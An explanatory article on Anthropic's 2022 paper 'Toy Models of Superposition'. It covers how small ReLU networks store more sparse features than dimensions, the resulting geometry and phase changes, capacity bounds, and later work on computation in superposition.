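# Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" (September 2022)

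## What is superposition, and how did the paper demonstrate it?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed with very small neural networks that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, provided that each property occurs rarely. This is called superposition. The sixteen authors worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and at Harvard. Their paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network has learned by examining its internal numbers. Superposition makes those numbers hard to interpret, and the authors cared about it largely because they saw it as an obstacle to making claims about the safety of AI systems.

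### Features, directions and neurons

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called activations. If the list has 512 numbers, the layer has 512 dimensions, and each input corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French.

That definition is loose, as "Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledges. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include "cat plus car" as readily as "cat", while counting only properties that humans understand would exclude those a protein-folding model has discovered but chemists have not. The paper tentatively defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admits that this is slightly circular.

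Features seem to correspond to directions in the activation space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", which suggests that one direction in the space represents gender. When several features are active at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

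The individual coordinates of a word embedding have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get a model that behaves identically. Other layers apply an activation function to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rotating the space before that step would change the result, so the individual coordinates matter. A layer like this has a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the coordinates of such a layer.

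A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, and some do. InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has neurons that respond mainly to curves at one particular angle. It also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for something these have in common and found nothing. Images optimised to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets side by side. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. They make it harder to trace how a network computes, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 possible connections between meanings. In large language models, neurons with a single meaning seem to be the exception.

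### The hypothesis and where it came from

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because networks represent more features than they have neurons. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons by giving each one an almost perpendicular direction. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in several others, an effect called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few are active together and interference seldom does harm. On this view, a small network is a noisy simulation of a much larger one that has a neuron for every feature.

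Polysemantic neurons do not prove the superposition hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. The survey therefore uses a stricter definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026). Under this definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can still recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

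The earliest work the Anthropic team knew of that applied the idea to artificial networks was about word meanings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses (clothing, drawn match, physical act) would have had, with larger weights for more common senses. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ones and retraining the embeddings. With a thousand such pairs, the vectors from one standard embedding method had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. They also recovered senses from ordinary embeddings with sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them.

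Olah and colleagues found something similar in the middle of InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers guessed that this let the network use fewer neurons, because a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. They called this arrangement superposition.

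This evidence was incomplete because the word-sense result concerns a fixed sum inside one word's vector, not features that switch on and off from one input to the next. Nobody has a list of InceptionV1's true features either, so nobody could check whether "car" and "dog" are among them or are only categories that a human observer would think of. Testing the hypothesis required a network whose features the experimenter knew beforehand.

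### The model

"Toy Models of Superposition" gets its list of features by inventing them. Each input to the model is a vector x of n numbers, one per feature. The paper treats x as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, and tests whether a smaller network can hold the same content. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity. Otherwise, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I, which sets how much an error in that feature adds to the loss.

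These choices match what the authors believed about natural data. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. There are far more properties worth detecting than there are neurons. Some properties are also more useful than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful in a network that must tell dog breeds apart.

The model squeezes x into a hidden vector h with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild x:

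h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Its column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, because an input with only feature i active, at strength 1, gives h = Wᵢ. To recover the feature, the model takes the dot product of h and Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. Using the same matrix to compress and reconstruct the input makes it clear which direction represents each feature. For a feature the model does not store, the bias provides a constant guess at its average value. For a stored feature, a negative bias can push small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to zero.

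Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance, over all inputs and features:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The control is the same model without the ReLU. Existing theory shows that such a linear model does best by keeping the m most important components of the data and discarding the rest.

No operation in the basic model acts on the coordinates of h separately, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis and, in the paper's strict sense, no neurons. The basic experiment therefore tests for superposition, not for polysemantic neurons. "Toy Models of Superposition" studies polysemantic neurons in variants with an activation function on the hidden layer.

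### What the trained models did

In the smallest demonstration, a model has two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features are dense, the model gives each of the two most important ones its own dimension, at right angles, and drops the other three, much as a linear model would. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops only the least important. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

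A larger run used 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues took two measurements for each feature. The first is the length of Wᵢ, which is near 1 if the model stores the feature and near 0 if it does not. The second measures how much other features share the direction of Wᵢ, by projecting them onto that direction and summing the squares.

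The linear model stored only the five most important features, each in its own dimension, and the ReLU model did the same on dense data. As sparsity rose, the ReLU model began to store extra features in antipodal pairs, starting with the less important ones, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition and negative biases appeared. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed essentially the same pattern. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap but some features are still not stored, from full representation, in which directions overlap and every feature is stored. The five-feature model passes from partial to full representation between 80% and 90% sparsity.

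Because the authors had built the data, they could read all this directly off W. No one had to guess what the features were.

The paper appeared on 14 September 2022 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, with code notebooks that reproduce its core diagrams. The authors had invited outside researchers to comment, and several repeated the experiments. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reproduced every plot of the basic results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also reproduced those experiments, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI, who produced similar plots, called the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". They all wrote their own code from an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code cannot explain the agreement. Redwood later published *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which uses a toy model to study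 how a few polysemantic neurons can do the computation of a larger number of monosemantic ones, whereas Anthropic's basic model only stores values and reads them back.

The replications settle what these small networks do, but not how much of it holds for a language model. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Why the ReLU makes sharing pay

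The two models differ only in a ReLU at the output, and yet one of them never profits from superposition. To explain this, the authors split the loss into two parts. For the linear model, adapting an earlier analysis of linear networks by Saxe and colleagues, they arrived at

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum is the feature benefit, which shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The right-hand sum is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap. The overlap is squared, so an overlap of −0.5 adds as much to the sum as one of +0.5.

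In the linear model, the benefit of superposition never outweighs the interference. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short proof for features that are independent, equally important and centred on zero, each with variance v. The linear model multiplies the input by WᵀW, which scales the n-dimensional feature space by its own factor λ along each of n perpendicular axes. The expected error is v times the sum of (1 − λ)² over those axes. With only m hidden dimensions, at least n − m of the factors must be zero, and each of those adds v to the error. The error therefore can't fall below (n − m)v, which the model reaches by storing m features perfectly and dropping the rest. Overlapping directions can at best match that error, however sparse the features are.

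Prieto and colleagues point out that when features are correlated rather than independent, interference can help even in a linear model. In text, "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so letting a little of one leak into the readout of the other improves the reconstruction. If the features vary together so closely that they span no more than m dimensions, where m is the number of hidden dimensions, a linear readout recovers all of them despite the overlaps.

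For the ReLU model Elhage and colleagues sorted inputs by how many features are active. As sparsity approaches 100%, nearly all inputs have one active feature or none. An input with none costs something only if a bias is positive. For an input with exactly one active feature, at strength 1, the loss is

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The interference now passes through a ReLU. If two directions point away from each other, Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, and the ReLU turns the negative interference into zero, so the overlap causes no error. For example, if only the first feature in an antipodal pair is active, at 0.8, the readout is 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second. The ReLU changes the −0.8 to 0, so both outputs are correct.

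In a pentagon, this works only partly. An active feature produces a signal of about −0.81 in the two features on the far side, and the ReLU removes it. The active feature also produces a signal of about +0.31 in its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, and the ReLU alone lets this through. The model learns a slightly negative bias that removes some of this noise, and longer feature vectors to compensate for the bias also reducing the true signal. The negative biases appear only once sparsity is high because they go with arrangements in which some interference is positive.

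The gain from a nonlinearity can be large. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner measured it for a nearly identical model that replaced the ReLU with a cubic activation function, had no bias, and allowed negative as well as positive inputs. If each feature is active with probability p, using m perpendicular directions reduces the error by an amount of order p·m compared with outputting zero for every feature. When there are more than m³ features and p is below roughly 1/m³, the best overlapping arrangement reduces the error by an amount of order p·m³.

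Shi and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a case small enough to work out by hand. Two independent features are each on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, and the hidden layer has one dimension. The model can store both features in that dimension, the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that h is the first minus the second. Or it can store only the first and always read the second as 0.

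| Features on | Probability | h when sharing | Readout when sharing | Squared error, sharing | Squared error, first feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | off, off | 0 | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | +1 | on, off | 0 | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | off, on | 0 | 1 |
| both | p² | 0 | off, off | 2 | 1 |

When two features share a dimension, the model fails only if both are on, because they cancel and it misses both. If each feature is independently on with probability p, the expected error is 2p². If the model stores only one feature, it misses the other whenever that other feature is on, so the expected error is p. When p is 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.10 without.

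The comparison slightly understates how well the single-feature option can do, because the bias allows a better guess than zero for the feature left out. Guessing its mean reduces the error to its variance, p(1 − p), or 0.09 at p = 0.1, which is still much higher than the error from sharing. Sharing loses its advantage as the features become more common, and the two options tie at p = 0.5 if the guess is zero, or at p = 1/3 if it is the mean. Below that point, the relative advantage of sharing grows as features become rarer, because the error from collisions falls with the square of p, while the error from leaving a feature out falls only in proportion to p.

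In the same example, the linear control has no ReLU, so the best readout of either feature from h explains exactly half of that feature's variance, whatever p is. The unexplained variance of the two features adds up to p(1 − p), the same error as storing one feature and guessing the mean of the other.

McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly, using the paper's own data, in which feature strengths are spread between 0 and 1, but leaving out the model's bias. He found an arrangement that the authors had overlooked. When both features are important and frequently active, the best weights can be about 0.71 for both features, with the same sign. The model then stores a scaled sum of the two features in the hidden number and outputs the same value for both.

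## What shapes do features in superposition form?

The trained models left each feature out, stored it in a direction that overlapped with others, or gave it a dimension of its own. Features seemed to switch abruptly between these outcomes, so Elhage and colleagues mapped where the switches happen. They also found that features that share dimensions form regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Later theory supports some of these findings and limits others.

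### Three outcomes for a feature

The smallest test has two features and one hidden dimension. One feature has importance 1, and the researchers varied the importance of the other, the "extra" feature, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often both features are active, from every input to 1% of inputs. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The result is a phase diagram, a map with one region for each outcome. When features are common, the model stores only the more important one. When they are rare enough, it stores both in the single dimension as an antipodal pair.

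Elhage and colleagues compared this map with a theoretical one, made by calculating the loss of three fixed arrangements and choosing the lowest. The arrangement W = [1, 0] drops the extra feature, W = [0, 1] drops the other one, and W = [1, −1] stores both as a pair. In the paper's data, each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. Suppose the extra feature's importance I is at most 1. Dropping the extra feature and guessing its mean gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). The pair fails only when both features are active. Each readout is then wrong by the strength of the weaker feature, which gives an average loss of p²(1 + I)/6. The pair is therefore better when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.57 for equally important features and 0.16 when the extra feature is a tenth as important.

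At that boundary, the two losses are equal, but they change at different rates as p changes. The lowest achievable loss therefore has a kink there, and the best weights jump from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Physicists call this kind of change first-order.

McGrath's exact solution, which Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, makes the boundaries look less uniform. He calculated the loss for every possible pair of weights, rather than just three candidates, by integrating only over the inputs for which the ReLU's argument is positive. In part of the map, the best weights change gradually from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurry patch where the regions meet in the trained models' diagram. The change from the antipodal pair to his "confused feature" solution, which outputs the same value for both features, appears to be abrupt.

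That extra regime is partly due to the missing bias. For two equally important features, the confused solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Dropping one feature gives a loss of p/3 if the model outputs zero for it. If a bias supplies the feature's mean instead, the loss falls to p/3 − p²/4, and the confused solution is no better than dropping a feature.

With three features in two dimensions, a model can put two features in one dimension and give the third a dimension to itself. The extra feature can be either part of the pair or the one left alone. The maps again show distinct regions with sharp borders. The theoretical map leaves out one natural candidate, in which all three features share the plane as a triangle. Sachan reproduced these maps and found that they look quite different with other activation functions.

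### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained larger models, with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. The sum of all the squared weights roughly counts the stored features, because each stored feature contributes about 1 and each missing one about 0. Dividing 30 by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature. As features become rarer, this number falls, but it has flat stretches at 1 and at 1/2. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

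An average can hide differences between features, so the researchers defined a dimensionality for each one:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the model stores the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. In an antipodal pair, the feature and its partner each add 1 to the denominator, so D = 1/2. In a pentagon, the feature adds 1, its two neighbours at 72 degrees add about 0.095 each, and the two features at 144 degrees add about 0.655 each. The total is 2.5, so D = 2/5. Lengthening all five vectors by the same factor doesn't change D, because the length cancels.

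When the researchers plotted Dᵢ for every feature, the values clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponded to a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions it fills | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a box with its top face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

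Features that the model does not store have a D of 0. In every row, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, so the values for a whole shape add up to the number of dimensions it fills. Elhage and colleagues saw that the values for a whole model also added up to its number of dimensions when the packing was efficient. Fred Zhang, a theorist at Berkeley, explained why in a comment on the paper. In linear algebra, the leverage scores of a set of vectors always add up to the number of dimensions the vectors span, and D roughly equals the leverage score when the vectors are spread evenly in all directions.

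### Points on a sphere

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how to place electrons on a sphere so that their mutual repulsion has the least energy. The connection comes from the loss on inputs with one active feature. Suppose that all features are equally important, that the biases are zero, and that each stored feature has length 1. The feature benefit is then constant, and only the interference remains:

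Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Training then amounts to arranging points on a sphere to minimise an energy. This resembles the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere, except that only points less than 90 degrees apart repel each other. The two problems often have the same solution. For example, eight features and eight electrons both form a square antiprism, rather than the cube one might expect.

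For five electrons the solution is a triangular bipyramid, two three-sided pyramids joined at the base. It consists of a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it, so three of the features have D = 2/3 and two have D = 1/2. Elhage and colleagues found no cluster at D = 3/5, the value that five equal shares of three dimensions would give. The seven-point solution also splits, into a pentagon and a pair, and the octahedron splits into three pairs.

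Features in perpendicular subspaces never interfere with each other. In a model made of small separate shapes, each feature can therefore interfere with only a few others, so it is unlikely to face interference from several at once. The researchers suggested, but did not prove, that this is why a 30-dimensional model breaks up into shapes of one, two or three dimensions.

### Unequal and correlated features

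Real features are not interchangeable, so Elhage and colleagues changed the ideal case one step at a time. They began with five features, each active on 5% of inputs, which form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. The other four features moved away from one that was made more frequent and closer to one that was made rarer. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the model dropped the rare feature. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, so this change is first-order too. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers had to train each model several times and keep the best run.

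Correlations matter more, because they determine which features share dimensions. In one set of experiments, the features in each group were always active on the same inputs, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the models placed the members of each pair at right angles, so they could not interfere with each other. In a larger model with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, each group formed a nearly perpendicular set, and all the overlap was between groups. If real networks did the same, a researcher who looked only at inputs from one domain could largely ignore superposition.

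Two dimensions are too few for this arrangement when there are three correlated pairs. When the features were active on fewer than about 5% of inputs, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another. When features a and b merge, the model keeps only their average direction, (a + b)/√2, and can no longer distinguish them. All three pairs had merged by the time the features were active on a quarter of inputs. Above a half, the solution matched principal component analysis, the standard linear method of compression.

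Features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions, where they can share a dimension without error. Because the groupings follow correlations in the data, separately trained models may well group the same features. That would make it harder to detect polysemantic neurons by comparing models, a method that could work if the groupings were random.

### Jumps during training

The shapes form in sudden jumps during training. In a model whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw the dimensionality of individual features stay level and then jump, sometimes as two features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models are made up of many such jumps. McGrath's solution may explain the jumps, because for some settings the loss has two separate minima and a model could move from one to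 the other.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyzes these shapes for models with two hidden dimensions and inputs with exactly one active feature. It gives a formula for the loss and a proof that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero and training slows down. In training runs with six features, the loss plateaued at the values the formula gives for these polygons and their variants, and fell when the weights moved from one shape to another, for example from a square to a pentagon. Most of these runs started near a square or from weights sampled to fit a small dataset.

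Chen and colleagues also show that training may not find the best shape. With six features, a hexagon has a loss of 0.048, compared with 0.069 for a pentagon, which omits one feature. A Bayesian analysis, which calculates the most probable weights for a given amount of data, predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues observed the switch between 600 and 700 examples when they sampled weights directly, but never saw it happen under gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues had noted that their models do not arrange six independent features in a hexagon. At least in the sparse limit, this may be because of how the models were trained, not because another shape is better.

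### How general is the geometry?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was "at least partly idiosyncratic to the toy model". Later work supports their doubts about the shapes more than their doubts about the three outcomes.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, from Redwood, treats the same quantity D as a limited resource called capacity. Each feature can receive between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the optimum, a little more capacity must lower the loss equally for all features that share dimensions, since otherwise the model could lower its loss by moving capacity between them. Features can share dimensions if each extra increment of capacity helps less than the last, but if it helps more, every feature ends up with either 0 or 1.

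In their model, which uses a squared activation instead of a ReLU, whether features share a dimension depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much of a variable's variation comes from rare extreme values. Features share only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Sparse features easily meet this condition, since a feature that is normally distributed with probability p and zero otherwise has a kurtosis of 3/p. For a kurtosis k, features share if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold set by how scarce dimensions are. More important features each get a whole dimension, and less important ones get none. The range is empty at k = 3 and widens as features become sparser.

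The three outcomes also occur in the Redwood researchers' model, but the small shapes do not. The researchers proved that any arrangement that uses all the capacity divides into blocks of features, with no interference between blocks. The polytopes in Anthropic's model correspond to small blocks, whereas the Redwood model always forms one large, less orderly block. This suggests that the pentagons and tetrahedra depend on the architecture.

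*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proved more about the geometry of the ReLU model, assuming that the values of D add up to exactly m, the number of hidden dimensions. No feature's D can exceed its leverage score, introduced in Zhang's comment, and the leverage scores also add up to m, so each D must equal its score. This is possible only if every Wᵢ is an eigenvector of WWᵀ, meaning that multiplying Wᵢ by that matrix changes its length but not its direction. Eigenvectors scaled by different factors are perpendicular, so the features fall into groups in perpendicular subspaces. Within each group, they are spread evenly in all directions, an arrangement known as a tight frame. A group with one more feature than it has dimensions must be a simplex (a pair, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

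Ivanov and colleagues checked the assumption in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally important features. The total was close to m throughout, falling slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several subspaces. They have not tested the assumption outside toy models. The theorem explains why separate shapes are perpendicular but not why they are small, since hundreds of evenly spread vectors in a single 30-dimensional subspace would also satisfy it.

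Correlations in the data change the shapes. Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU model on twelve features whose correlations run in a circle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the model arranged the features in a circle, as a linear model does. At six, it switched to antipodal pairs, and at twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension. They then used real text, recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of Wikipedia. With 200 hidden dimensions, words of related meaning formed clusters. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

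Weight decay has this effect because filtering out interference requires larger weights. Each stored feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. A model that exploits correlations the way a linear model does needs a total of only m, the number of hidden dimensions. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" lying near "December". This fits the earlier finding that correlated features move side by side when there is no room to separate them, and it makes regular polytopes a poor guide to how features will be arranged in a network trained on text.

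### Many features and the limit on packing

The regular shapes also matter less as models grow. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, a team at MIT trained the ReLU model on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow models, the features split into a stored group, whose directions had substantial length, and a group with lengths near zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the researchers widened the hidden layer, the share of stored features rose continuously to 100%, even though each feature was still either stored or not, as in the two-feature experiment.

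The critical width follows from comparing two costs. Leaving a feature out adds an error that does not depend on the width m. Storing all n features adds interference, which grows roughly as E² log(n/E)/m, where E is the mean number of active features. The two balance when m is of the order of

E log(n/E)

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, this is about 265 times a constant of order one. If some features are more frequent than others, the model stores the rare ones last and needs more width to store them all. The MIT team's calculation treats the overlaps between features as random noise and ignores shapes, but it still predicts the number of stored features and the loss well.

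The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Recovering every signal of length n with at most k nonzero entries requires at least a constant times k log(n/k) measurements. Elhage and colleagues applied this bound to their model. It holds if the model reconstructs all such inputs accurately and W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Since about E = (1 − S)n features are active at once, the required width is on the order of E log(n/E), or equivalently −n(1 − S) log(1 − S).

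The bound means that if each feature is active at a fixed rate, a layer cannot hold exponentially many features, even though it has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions. Adding features also increases the number active at once, so the number a model can recover grows only in proportion to its width. The sparser the features, the more the model can recover per dimension. Ignoring the constant, the formula gives a limit of about 22 features per dimension if each is active on 1% of inputs, and about 145 if each is active on 0.1%.

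Compressed sensing gives a width below which no method can recover every sparse input. The MIT result instead gives the width below which a trained model has a lower average error if it leaves some features out, even though it could assign a direction to each.

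## Do real networks store and compute features this way?

The basic toy model stores features and reads them back unchanged, whereas a layer of a real network also computes new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks can compute new features while features share neurons, and they built a small model to test this. The evidence from trained image and language models is less direct, because nobody has a list of those models' true features.

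### Computing with shared neurons

The researchers first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the storage model, which gives it neurons in the strict sense. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common. When each feature was active on 4% of inputs or fewer, the best of 1,000 trained models represented each feature with a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs. But the model doesn't need a ReLU in the hidden layer to copy its input. If that layer has a bias, training makes the bias positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU changes nothing.

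Computing an absolute value does require the ReLU:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.6. One feature therefore needs two neurons, one for each sign. Active features in this experiment can therefore lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The model has separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

With three features and six neurons, the trained model used the two-neuron solution for every feature. Elhage and colleagues then gave the model 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing neurons. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it.

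When features were active on 30% of inputs or more, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and carried the less important features. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron seems to respond to one feature if one examines only its strongest activations, and to several if one includes the weaker ones. The Anthropic team had already seen this pattern in language models.

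The paper traces how one model, in which only a few neurons served more than one feature, controlled interference. Suppose a neuron serves features A and B with input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1. When A alone is 1, the neuron correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds a false 1 to B's. When B alone is −1, it correctly adds 1 to B's output but also adds a false 1 to A's. The trained model used unequal weights instead, such as input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. With these weights, B = −1 still adds the correct 1 to B's output but adds only a false 0.25 to A's, while A = 1 adds the correct 1 to A's output and a false 4 to B's.

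A second neuron corrects that large error. It fires when A is positive and pushes B's total output below zero, which the final ReLU then sets to zero. This can also erase a real signal from B when both features are active, but sparse features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues found two such pairs of neurons in the model. They left open whether the absolute value is typical of what networks can compute in superposition.

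### Why computing needs more width than storing

A theoretical limit comes from Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They studied networks that receive a set of on-or-off features, few of them active at once, and must output N new ones, such as "A and B" for N chosen pairs. Storing the N results takes only on the order of log N dimensions. Computing them takes at least on the order of

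√(N log N)

neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need about 20 dimensions to store and several thousand neurons to compute.

The proof works by counting parameters. An architecture that can produce its N outputs in any order, depending only on its weights, needs at least N! different weight settings, and specifying one of them takes about N log N bits. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least on the order of N log N, so m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes N features with about √N log N neurons, which is close to this limit.

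The logarithmic figure for storage assumes that the number of features active at once stays fixed as N grows. The compressed-sensing bound, which makes capacity proportional to width, assumes instead that each feature is active at a fixed rate, so the two don't conflict. Shi and colleagues point out that the computing bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family, and that a network built for one task may need far fewer neurons.

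Their survey describes such a case, a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes "A and B" for every pair of inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. The result for a given pair is the average of the neurons that receive both inputs. Other active inputs sometimes activate the same neurons, but the average is still accurate if few inputs are on.

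These constructions show what suitable weights could do, but training might never find them. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their mechanisms, which routes inputs to shared channels for particular outputs, in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers make every pairwise "and" readable without any training. Being able to read such a feature from a real network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

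### The compressed-computation dispute

In a toy model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, training seemed to find such a solution. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. Its average error per active feature was below 0.083, the error of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network first placed its features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carried this input past the neurons to the output. Because the directions were not quite perpendicular, a little of each feature leaked into the readouts of others. The neurons' task was therefore equivalent to fitting

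y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the leakage. A network could lower its loss by fitting part of Mx, without computing more than 50 ReLUs well.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. When they scaled up a random M, the advantage grew until the entries reached a typical size of about 0.03. A network trained with the leakage also lost its advantage as soon as they removed the leakage and continued training, so the leakage did more than help training reach a good solution. The curves come from single runs, and they couldn't fully explain the trained weights, but the dependence on M is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

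Changing the loss likely produced the computation in superposition that the first model lacked. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. Under a squared loss, an error of 1 on one feature adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.5 on four features. Under the fourth power, it adds four times as much, so the loss penalises ignoring half the features more heavily.

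With the squared loss, their network still computed only 50 of the 100 features. With the fourth-power loss, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the 50-feature solution's. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. For every pair of features that used the same number of neurons, the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the other's neurons, and the strongest output always switched to the other feature. The outputs were systematically too small, which limits leakage into inactive features.

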